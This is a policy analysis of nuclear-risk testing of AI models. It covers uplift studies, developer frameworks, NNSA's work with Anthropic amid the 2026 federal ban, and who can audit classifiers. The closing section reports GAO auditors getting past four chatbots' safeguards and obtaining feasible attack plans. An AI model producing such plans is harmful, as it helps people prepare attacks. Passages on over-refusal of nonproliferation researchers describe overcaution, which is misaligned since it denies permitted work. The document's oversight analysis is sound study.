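The most detailed public test of nuclear uplift appeared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people without expert knowledge to write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. They came from Amazon, the developer, and Nemesys, its contractor, so both companies were reporting on their own work. The results resemble those for Nova 2.0 Lite, but the number of participants differs and neither paper links the two studies.

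The nuclear task covered acquiring fissile material and smuggling it across a border, but not designing a weapon. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that introductory physics courses teach little about weapon design, and that the main danger from amateurs was theft and smuggling. Participants in the nuclear group therefore needed no scientific training, and had taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

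The researchers divided the nuclear participants into three groups:

- 44 people planned for a day with only a search engine.
- 46 people planned for a day with the AI model.
- 45 people planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second.

Comparing the people who started with the model to everyone who started without it shows whether the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing the last group's two versions shows whether the model helps someone improve an existing plan.

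At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security operations graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, the model raised scores by a tenth of the scale or more for both new and revised plans, and the differences were statistically significant.

| Nuclear measure | Result with the model | Threshold |
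|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | None found | One measure passing both comparisons |
| Plans that experts rated at expert level or above | 26% | 10% |
| Plans for which the model gave scientific or technical instruction | 97% | 70% |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of delivering the material | 8% | 17% |

The finding of no material uplift is fairly convincing evidence against a large effect. The second-day group had four extra hours to improve their plans, and no group spent those hours with only a search engine. Any benefit from the extra time would therefore have looked like a benefit from the model, yet the model still did not reach the threshold. With 46 people in one group and 89 in the other, a study will usually detect a difference of half the typical spread between plans but will often miss a smaller one. Correcting for the many measures makes small differences even harder to detect.

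Experts gave the rating behind the 26% figure only to plans written with the model, so the study does not show how many people might have produced expert-level plans without it. Gupta and colleagues still recommended, as a medium priority, finding out why the model helped people reach that level.

The 17% threshold has a weak basis. It comes from 23 known thefts or transfers of dangerous nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, leaving four possible successes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%, a range that includes the study's 8%. The data also omit smugglers whom nobody noticed. An expert's guess about a written plan is also not directly comparable to the outcome of a real theft.

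Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with substantial expertise, because they wanted to measure whether a model lets amateurs do things they couldn't do before. Their study therefore doesn't address how much a model could help a government's weapons programme, which already has physicists and may have nuclear material.

### How OpenAI treats nuclear risk now

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage severe risks from its models, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks as one category. In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of "Research Categories".

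OpenAI measures tracked capabilities for each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For a research category, it promises to study the threat, develop tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model family, opens with ratings for the three tracked categories, so nuclear risk has no rating of its own.

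OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company does not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails, but its later statements suggest that measurement is at least part of the problem. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

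OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it includes nuclear attacks among the risks to manage. But its two higher risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI promises to continue its research and to consult national security officials. Its 2025 framework says that if a model could significantly help someone acquire a nuclear weapon undetected, the company would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Without regular nuclear tests, OpenAI might not know when a model had become that capable.

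Some developers still assess nuclear risk and others do not. The contents list of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse under one heading. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing the strength of existing efforts against proliferation. That argument is reasonable for an amateur who cannot obtain plutonium, but weaker for a state that already has some.

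### Stewart's five questions

These tests measure how much dangerous help a model gives, which does not settle what it should refuse. Ian Stewart, who has experimented with language models at CNS, proposed a way to decide. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production Processes*, suggested asking:

1. Can the model produce relevant output at all?
2. Does it add anything, or only repackage what is online?
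3. Would preventing the output be reasonable and proportionate?
4. Does the law restrict it?
5. Is it practical to control, given that anyone can download some models?

For example, a researcher might give a model ten years of a trading company's published customs records and ask:

*Which of these purchases would a nuclear safeguards inspector want the company to explain?*

A current model could attempt this, and a good answer would add something to the public records, because finding a pattern in thousands of entries might take an analyst weeks. Refusing would be disproportionate, because governments already publish lists of the goods whose export they control, and a smuggler would learn little more from the answer. The law probably does not forbid answering either. Export rules cover technical assistance, as Stewart notes, but the researcher is not asking for help to make anything. Restricting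 the answer would also achieve little, since the researcher could use a downloadable model instead. Stewart's questions therefore favour answering.

A test based on classification would check only whether the answer contained protected information. It would allow the customs records but could block the model's conclusion, which the researcher needs, because that conclusion might match a secret American assessment of the company.

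Classification can also be too lenient. Stewart gives the example of someone who asks a model about flaws in the finish of a machined metal part. The advice may contain no secrets, but it could give a novice practical skill they lack, and giving it to a foreigner might break export rules. A test that checked only for Restricted Data would miss such requests, but NNSA's risk indicators may catch some of them because the indicators describe signs of weapons work as well as secrets.

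Stewart's questions have no assigned weights, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about what is proportionate. A classification guide at least gives officials a written rule to follow.

Stewart also complained that language models often would not help nonproliferation researchers analyse text about a particular case. Pan and Bajema had concentrated on other problems, such as invented facts, so his complaint adds evidence that restrictions were already hindering some specialists by February 2024. He suggested letting approved groups bypass the classifier, with careful controls on who qualified. He also warned that classifiers might miss questions in less common languages, because most of their training examples are probably in widely spoken ones.

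### Grading without the secrets

Outside specialists can compare a model's answer with published science, a web search, or the work of people who had no model, but not with secret design knowledge. If a model worked out a correct detail that nobody had published, they might well mark it wrong. They might also accept a convincing mistake. This problem grows as models improve, because better models can go further beyond what a grader can look up.

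Retired weapons designers would recognise a correct answer, but hiring them would not solve the problem because the secrecy rules still bind them. They are therefore less free to grade than outsiders who know less about weapons. Some of the nuclear graders in the July study may have qualified through decades of technical work at reactors. That experience would help them judge answers about handling nuclear material, but would be of little help with weapon design.

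Focusing on theft and smuggling reduces the secrecy problem but does not remove it. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's update after its workshops with the Vienna Center, notes that details of how sites protect their material may be sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. Developers who lack those details struggle to design realistic tests or decide what score should worry them. The Forum believes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details. The July study did something similar by basing its smuggling task on real cases.

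Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the military division of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, both design warheads, so either could use its classified knowledge to grade answers that a private contractor cannot. The British would be a less independent check on NNSA than the French, because Britain and the United States have exchanged weapons information under an agreement since 1958. Because of that agreement, British experts could also discuss a disputed answer with NNSA in detail, which a private contractor without clearances could not do. OpenAI's 2025 framework, however, mentions only US officials in its plans for responding to nuclear risk.

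## The laboratories as customers, and the 2026 ban on Anthropic

Many of the people best able to grade a model's nuclear answers work at the American weapons laboratories. Since 2025, the laboratories have also become large users of AI models, including models from companies whose products the government might test.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the national laboratories in January 2025. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared with Livermore and Sandia researchers. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. The company also promised to support the laboratories' nuclear security work, with a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security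 clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the deal the same day and said that staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI models in hundreds of applications.

Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. By late August 2025 the computer was running OpenAI's models for national security research, which NNSA (2025) said would include studies of how plutonium ages.

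Livermore was Anthropic's largest known customer among the weapons laboratories. FedScoop reported that the company offered Claude to the laboratory's entire staff, as many as 10,000 people, after a pilot and an event where thousands of Livermore scientists learned about the technology. In Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, the laboratory's chief technology officer, Greg Herweg, said the expansion showed how AI could amplify the work of leading researchers. Livermore was due to receive a version with FedRAMP High approval, the top federal security rating for unclassified cloud services.

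Both companies also joined the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025. When Anthropic announced its part in the mission, it listed the nuclear classifier and the Livermore rollout together as past projects with the department.

*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two weapons laboratories would lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion and nuclear fuel. Companies provide much of the mission's support. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The Department of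 Energy counted 297 research projects at 369 institutions by the mission's first anniversary.

### Tester, adviser and customer

NNSA has tested a developer's models for nuclear risk and advised the developer on which conversations to flag. NNSA's laboratories also use products from that developer and its main rival.

Government users can also get models with different limits from the public's. Anthropic makes the Claude Gov models for national security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes them as having different AI safeguards from the civilian models and being able to analyse documents marked Top Secret. Anthropic also lifted some of its usual restrictions on how government customers may use them. Nobody has said publicly whether NNSA's staff use Claude Gov, but they do have access to classified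 systems. In June 2026 NNSA opened a cloud with Amazon that can process Restricted Data up to the Secret level, partly for its first Genesis Mission work (NNSA, 2026). If NNSA put a language model there, a laboratory scientist could discuss warhead measurements with it in detail, while an arms control researcher at a university would still have only the public version.

People have a conflict of interest when they must judge something impartially but have another reason to want a particular verdict. They may have done nothing wrong. If a Los Alamos scientist found that a reasoning model could supply a missing step in a weapon design, the finding would be awkward for a laboratory whose managers had just praised the model and whose staff relied on it.

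Los Alamos has both assessed and used OpenAI's models. It helped to evaluate o1's reasoning and worked with OpenAI to study whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. It then agreed to install a model from the same series as o1. The Department of Energy has even more at stake, because it has promised to double American scientific productivity within a decade and needs the companies' help. Wilkinson notes that large teams applying for its $293 million in Genesis funding had to include a private partner.

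The laboratories' reliance on AI tools may matter more than what they pay for them, because a laboratory that has rebuilt its daily work around a tool has a reason to avoid trouble with its maker. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that the major AI companies offered their services to the government cheaply in 2025, hoping they would be widely adopted.

In the WIRED article, Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to very sensitive national security data. A model on an isolated classified network does not send scientists' questions back to its developer, so the usual privacy concern about chatbots applies less here. But the developer's employees can still learn from the work. OpenAI's cleared researchers advise the laboratories on using its models, and Anthropic said it would feed what it learned from the department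 back into its tools. Most of those lessons are probably harmless, such as how physicists like to check a calculation. But Khlaaf's earlier objection assumed that Claude had never seen nuclear secrets, which becomes less safe to assume as companies and laboratories work more closely together.

There is a good case for choosing testers who use chatbots regularly. A weapons scientist who has tried a chatbot twice may ask it one hard question, get a vague answer and conclude that it is harmless. A colleague who uses it every day will know to give it the relevant papers, let it run calculations and try several times. This is presumably why Anthropic paired each biologist in its crop disease trial with a skilled user.

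Classified use also produces evidence about what the models can do that outsiders cannot collect. A plutonium specialist using Venado can compare a model's answer with measurements that are still secret. If the model saves that specialist a month of work, it might also save time for a foreign weapons programme with capable physicists. NNSA's announcement about Venado described how the models would help its scientists but did not discuss what that help implied about similar models sold to the public.

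Livermore's staff might improve the limits on nuclear answers for outsiders. Those who use Claude for unclassified work on nuclear safeguards may get some of the same refusals as a specialist at a small institute, and they can complain to colleagues who advise NNSA.

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, although no public evidence shows that it has changed a test result. The conflict would not always make NNSA more lenient. A laboratory that likes a model has some reason to play down its dangers, but little reason to care how often the public version refuses analysts' questions. The public version could therefore give too much help with weapons and too little with verification.

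NNSA could reduce the conflict of interest and keep the expertise by adopting and publishing a rule that people who choose or promote a developer's products may not test them. The rule would have to cover contractors as well as federal officials, since a private company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos for the agency. NNSA may already separate these jobs internally, but it has not publicly described such a rule.

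### Former NNSA heads at Anthropic

Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic formed a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its first members included two former heads of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council to Guide AI Use*. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* says Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency during the first Trump administration and had worked on nuclear security and counterterrorism. Hruby ran it under President Biden, when NNSA began testing Claude. Her Chicago Council on Global Affairs profile, *Jill Hruby*, also lists the Anthropic position.

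Anthropic (2025) said the council would help it find valuable national security applications, deepen its partnerships with government and support industry standards. Those standards could include nuclear ones, but the council's role is mainly in business and policy. There is no public evidence that either former administrator influenced the classifier, or that NNSA favoured Anthropic because of them.

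Former administrators know what the agency can share and whom to ask, which is useful to a company trying to work with it. But an NNSA scientist might find it harder to write a damning report about a company that a former boss advises. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* reported that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council at the time.

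### The order of 27 February 2026

Anthropic came into dispute with the Pentagon despite its ties to the nuclear agency. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Neither exception concerned what Claude tells the public about nuclear weapons, though such weapons did come up in the negotiations. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the standoff came to a head over a hypothetical nuclear attack. The two sides had debated whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile aimed at the United States.

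The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop its exceptions. At 3:47 p.m. Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and said that the government would not do business with the company again. The post did not exempt safety testing.

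It was unclear how the order applied to NNSA. Testing Claude for nuclear risk means using Claude, even if the purpose is to inspect it. Checking the labels from Anthropic's classifier is less clearly use, because Anthropic runs the classifier and NNSA only reviews the results. The refusal to do business with Anthropic might have covered both activities.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the confusion with a post barring the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found federally funded laboratories unsure whether they could keep using the model. The weapons laboratories had particular reason for doubt, because private contractors run them and they also do work for the military. NNSA's tests had depended on Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Amazon is also a Pentagon supplier. Taken literally,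 Hegseth's post would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Some agencies removed Claude within hours. On 3 March, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted Van Every's *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (2026), which directed staff to guidance on using Claude "in light of recent federal direction". Lawrence Berkeley is a Department of Energy laboratory but does not design weapons. The department did not announce a decision. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the agency was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as Trump had directed.

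The department gave almost the same answer in mid-March. By then, various agencies still had no formal guidance beyond Trump's post, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). The Hill noted NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear risk and reported that it was unclear how the dispute would affect critical missions such as nuclear weapons research.

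On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the order. She found evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's contracting position in the press. Breaking Defense counted 17 agencies among the defendants. The Department of Energy hosts a copy of the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) on its website, evidently because it thought its staff or contractors needed to see it.

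Lin delayed the injunction for seven days. On 2 April the government filed notice that it would appeal (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). The next day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status (GSA, 2026). Federal workers soon received notice that they could log back in to Claude (Swift, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, 2026).

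The order stood for 34 days before the injunction took effect, longer than the 30-day limit the 2024 memorandum sets for a round of testing.

The injunction could stop officials from enforcing the ban, but it could not make NNSA resume a voluntary partnership. Lin wrote that it did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products and left the defendants free to take any lawful action that had been available to them before the ban. NNSA could therefore decline to test the next Claude model for ordinary reasons, such as a staff shortage, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the dispute had influenced the decision.

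Anthropic's relations with the government later improved, though unevenly. In August a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld the other. Between those rulings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", but a Pentagon official replied the next day that the company was still blacklisted there (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The remaining designation concerns the military and its suppliers, and it did not stop the Department of Energy from accepting Anthropic's contribution to the Genesis Mission in October.

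### The tests and the classifier after the order

It is not publicly known whether NNSA stopped testing Claude because of the order or, if it did, whether it started again. The table shows, for each part of the work, how the order would probably have applied and what is publicly known.

| Work | Probable effect of the order | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's tests of Claude | Covered, because testers use the model | No announcement that they stopped or resumed |
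| NNSA's checks of the classifier's labels | Possibly covered, as business with Anthropic | No announcement that they stopped or resumed |
| The classifier on Claude's traffic | Not covered, because Anthropic runs it | Running in August 2025; no later status |
| Claude at Livermore | Covered | Available when Trump gave the order |
| OpenAI's models on Venado | Not covered | Running since August 2025 |

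Anthropic's return to the Genesis Mission is weak evidence about whether NNSA is testing its models. Officials can accept computing credits for fusion research without anyone in NNSA's counterterrorism office agreeing to examine a new model. Anthropic's later system cards also leave this unclear.

No announcement shows that NNSA moved its testing from Claude to another developer's models. OpenAI would have been a natural choice because it already had cleared researchers and a model on a classified computer. It had also said in January 2025 that it expected its work with the laboratories to lead to joint safety work on nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA's new cloud for Restricted Data would suit such tests, but the agency listed the cloud's uses as engineering, simulation and data analysis.

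Anthropic probably kept using the classifier after the order. In his post, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but he did not tell the company to stop using NNSA's advice. Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and had its own reasons to look for people trying to build weapons. It has not said since the order whether the classifier is still running.

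If the partnership did end, Anthropic could still change the classifier's threshold, retrain it for a new Claude model or correct obvious mistakes in how it handles news. But Anthropic could not ask NNSA for new risk indicators or have the agency confirm the labels on new examples.

Suppose one indicator treated interest in uranium enriched to almost 20% as a warning sign. Most power reactors today use uranium enriched to about 5%, but several new designs need the higher level. As companies built more of the new reactors, the classifier would flag more of their engineers. Anthropic might notice the false alarms, but it could not easily judge whether relaxing the indicator was safe, because NNSA may have been unable to explain why the indicator was on the list. Anthropic would probably also need NNSA's permission to show the list to an outside specialist.

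The opposite error, missing a conversation that should be flagged, would be harder to notice. If NNSA learned that a foreign programme was trying a new method, it could normally add an indicator for it. Without contact between NNSA and Anthropic, the classifier would keep missing conversations about that method, and Anthropic would see nothing unusual in its figures.

The government put this work at risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which nobody had publicly complained about the nuclear tests. One sentence exempting safety tests from the order would have avoided much of the problem. A separate agreement between NNSA and Anthropic could also have required notice before either side withdrew, giving them time to finish a round of tests and update the indicators.

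The dispute also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid criticising NNSA in public. If the company came to believe that the agency's labels marked too many arms control researchers as suspicious, it could say so, and Lin's ruling suggests that the government could not lawfully punish it for that. But Anthropic would still need NNSA's voluntary help to revise the labels, so it might prefer to raise the matter privately or leave the classifier unchanged.

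## Who outside the partnership can check the boundary

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said whether their nuclear work continued after the February 2026 ban. To find out, and to judge how good the nuclear boundary is, an outsider would need NNSA's risk indicators, the test prompts with the labels NNSA confirmed, and the classifier's false-positive rate in real conversations.

NNSA wrote the indicators and checked the test results, so it should have both on file. The false-positive rate is harder to get because only Anthropic has the conversations, and it may never have calculated a rate. An overseer with legal powers can demand an existing document, but will find it much harder to make a company produce a new measurement.

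### Congress and the auditors

Congress has the most power to check the boundary. Its committees approve NNSA's budget every year and can question officials in closed session. Members can receive classified information without a clearance because of their office, and some of their staff have clearances. A committee can also subpoena a private company, so it could get the indicators and the labelled prompts from NNSA, and any false-positive figures from Anthropic. No committee is known to have asked for them, although one could find out whether NNSA still tests Claude with a single written question. If a committee asked in closed session, the public might never hear the answer.

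At least two lawmakers have raised concerns about AI misuse with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records and can sue an agency that refuses. It audits NNSA regularly and has staff with security clearances. It has much less power over private companies and can mostly see only records of their government contracts. Since Anthropic calls its work with NNSA voluntary, GAO could probably get the indicators and labels from the agency but would need Anthropic's cooperation to get the false-positive rate. GAO normally publishes its reports, or a shortened version when the full report is sensitive.

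One of the two lawmakers, Representative August Pfluger, wrote to GAO on 17 March 2026 to ask how AI had changed what terrorists can do and how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work, and how those agencies work with technology companies to limit terrorists' use of AI (Pfluger, 2026). GAO accepted the request but was still waiting for staff to become free, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. An answer to the last question might touch on NNSA's work with Anthropic. None of the questions concerns legitimate users hindered by the limits.

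The Energy Department's inspector general is the overseer closest to NNSA. The office investigates the department from within but reports to both Congress and the secretary. It can read NNSA's records and, unlike GAO, can subpoena documents from a company when they bear on one of the department's programmes. Those documents might include Anthropic's records of the classifier's errors. The inspector general could also establish simple facts, such as whether testing stopped in February and whether NNSA's nonproliferation branch had any say in the labels. There is no known inspector general's report on the tests or the classifier.

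### CAISI after June 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed that renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let it examine models before and after release.

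However, CAISI cannot compel NNSA to share the indicators or Anthropic to disclose the false-positive rate. It also has little experience with nuclear risks, because the 2024 memorandum assigned the testing of AI models for those risks to the Energy Department.

CAISI can no longer tell the public much either. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By late October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press said officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the center had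 no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The center's partners can still publish. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark through its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A partner could publish a nuclear benchmark the same way.

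### Information requests and outside researchers

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The law covers NNSA but not Anthropic, so a requester could get the false-positive rate only if the company had sent it to the agency. NNSA could withhold classified records, a company's confidential business information, and anything another law protects, including nuclear information controlled under the 1982 law. It would almost certainly withhold the indicators and probably the labelled prompts.

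Requesters might have more success with routine records, such as the dates of agreements or a list of the offices that took part, but they would need to be patient. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026) reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

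Outside researchers have no legal right to any of this. They can ask a chatbot harmless nuclear questions and count how many it refuses, but they can't count the questions that are flagged without the user being told. No official overseer is known to have run even this limited test.

| Overseer | Risk indicators | Labelled test prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Yes, from NNSA | Yes, from NNSA or Anthropic | By subpoena, if Anthropic has calculated it |
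| GAO | Yes, from NNSA | Probably, from NNSA | Only if Anthropic agrees |
| Inspector general | Yes, from NNSA | Probably, from NNSA | Possibly by subpoena, if it exists |
| CAISI | Only if NNSA agrees | Only if NNSA or Anthropic agrees | Only if Anthropic agrees |
| Information request | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Only if NNSA holds it and releases it |
| Outside researcher | Only if NNSA agrees | Only if NNSA or Anthropic agrees | No, but can measure refusals |

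### The secret testing programme

The government set up another way to test AI models in 2026, and its first months give some idea of what outsiders can learn from such work. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out or assist cyber operations. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the company and the government select together. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to license models.

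The National Security Agency, a different body from NNSA, has the leading role. It helps to design the process, and after consulting other officials, its director decides which models are covered. The order does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. The order does not mention the Energy Department or nuclear weapons either, although the agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate". As published, it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at weapons physics.

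The Energy Department's known part in this is to help companies protect their AI technology, under the national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress may oversee that work. The service also warned that the voluntary programme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

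On 3 August the White House said that the framework for companies was complete, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Later that month the National Security Agency's deputy director discussed the programme without saying which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

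Lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in early August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). They had some grounds. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that while officials were still writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before wider release. About 100 organisations had early access to such models, under unpublished criteria.

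### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the trusted partners. It sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the defendants were two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were not among them.

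The government answered on 30 October, 84 days after the request. It found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long, as is a draft executive order that the government cited as its record on legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access. The government's reasons for withholding the records included national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential customer lists and legal privilege. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

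A request for NNSA's records would probably have much the same result, since the agency could give similar reasons for withholding them. But the suit forced the government to produce an index with the date, length and a short description of each record it withheld. If a similar index from NNSA listed test results or comments on the classifier dated after February 2026, outsiders would know that the partnership had continued, even without seeing the records.

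Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and offers no way to obtain the criteria or results through information requests. That is a fair description of the order, but GAO's powers and the Freedom of Information Act come from Congress and apply whether or not a president mentions them. Someone still has to use them, however, and an agency with classified records can then withhold most of what a requester wants.

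De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is necessary and points to export controls as a better model. For decades, the government has published the encryption strengths and computer speeds at which its rules apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. NNSA could similarly publish a paragraph on the kinds of help the nuclear boundary is meant to prevent and the kinds of research it is meant to allow, while keeping the indicators controlled. An arms control researcher could then at least tell whether a refusal was a mistake or the intended result.

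### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu on how to add outside evidence to the programme without declassifying it. Liu mainly objects that the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with technical knowledge is in a position to catch its mistakes. She proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are institutes, usually run by universities or nonprofits, that work for the government under long-term agreements and have secure buildings and cleared staff.

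A centre would run the classified tests and report to the government whether a model exceeds the threshold, or that the tests could not determine this. The National Security Agency's director would still decide, but with a record written by someone else. Liu argues that the centres have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work and AI companies do not fund them.

The full memo, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. After the first year, each evaluation would therefore cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. Liu considered CAISI for the job but thought its budget was too small to test that many models within 30 days each.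 A second proposal would have the standards institute publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, at a one-off cost of $2.5 million.

Having different organisations set the standard and test against it would help with nuclear answers too, since NNSA supplied the indicators for Anthropic's classifier and then confirmed its labels. But Liu's proposal is harder to apply here. The centres Liu names are known for cyber work, while the obvious candidates with nuclear expertise are Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which are also federally funded research and development centres. AI companies don't fund these labs significantly, but lab staff depend on the companies' models, so Liu's test of independence would not reveal the conflict of interest that matters most here.

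The centres' reports would also be classified, so only people with clearances could verify the evidence, and it would reassure a cleared official more than a researcher at a small institute. The federation's earlier and more public-minded proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, calls for a new centre under the Commerce Department to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models. That centre could study refusals without using classified material, though it would need nuclear specialists to write the questions.

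### GAO's covert test

GAO's test of chatbots shows that an outside auditor can examine AI safeguards without the companies' help. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the test. GAO finished the report on 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

After talking to experts, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) chose two scenarios, an attack with a homemade explosive and an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of the scenarios. The auditors posed as ordinary users and ran the experiment once on each platform.

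All four platforms produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. GAO reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the auditors got past them every time. To check that the plans would work, GAO did its own research and surveillance and interviewed experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

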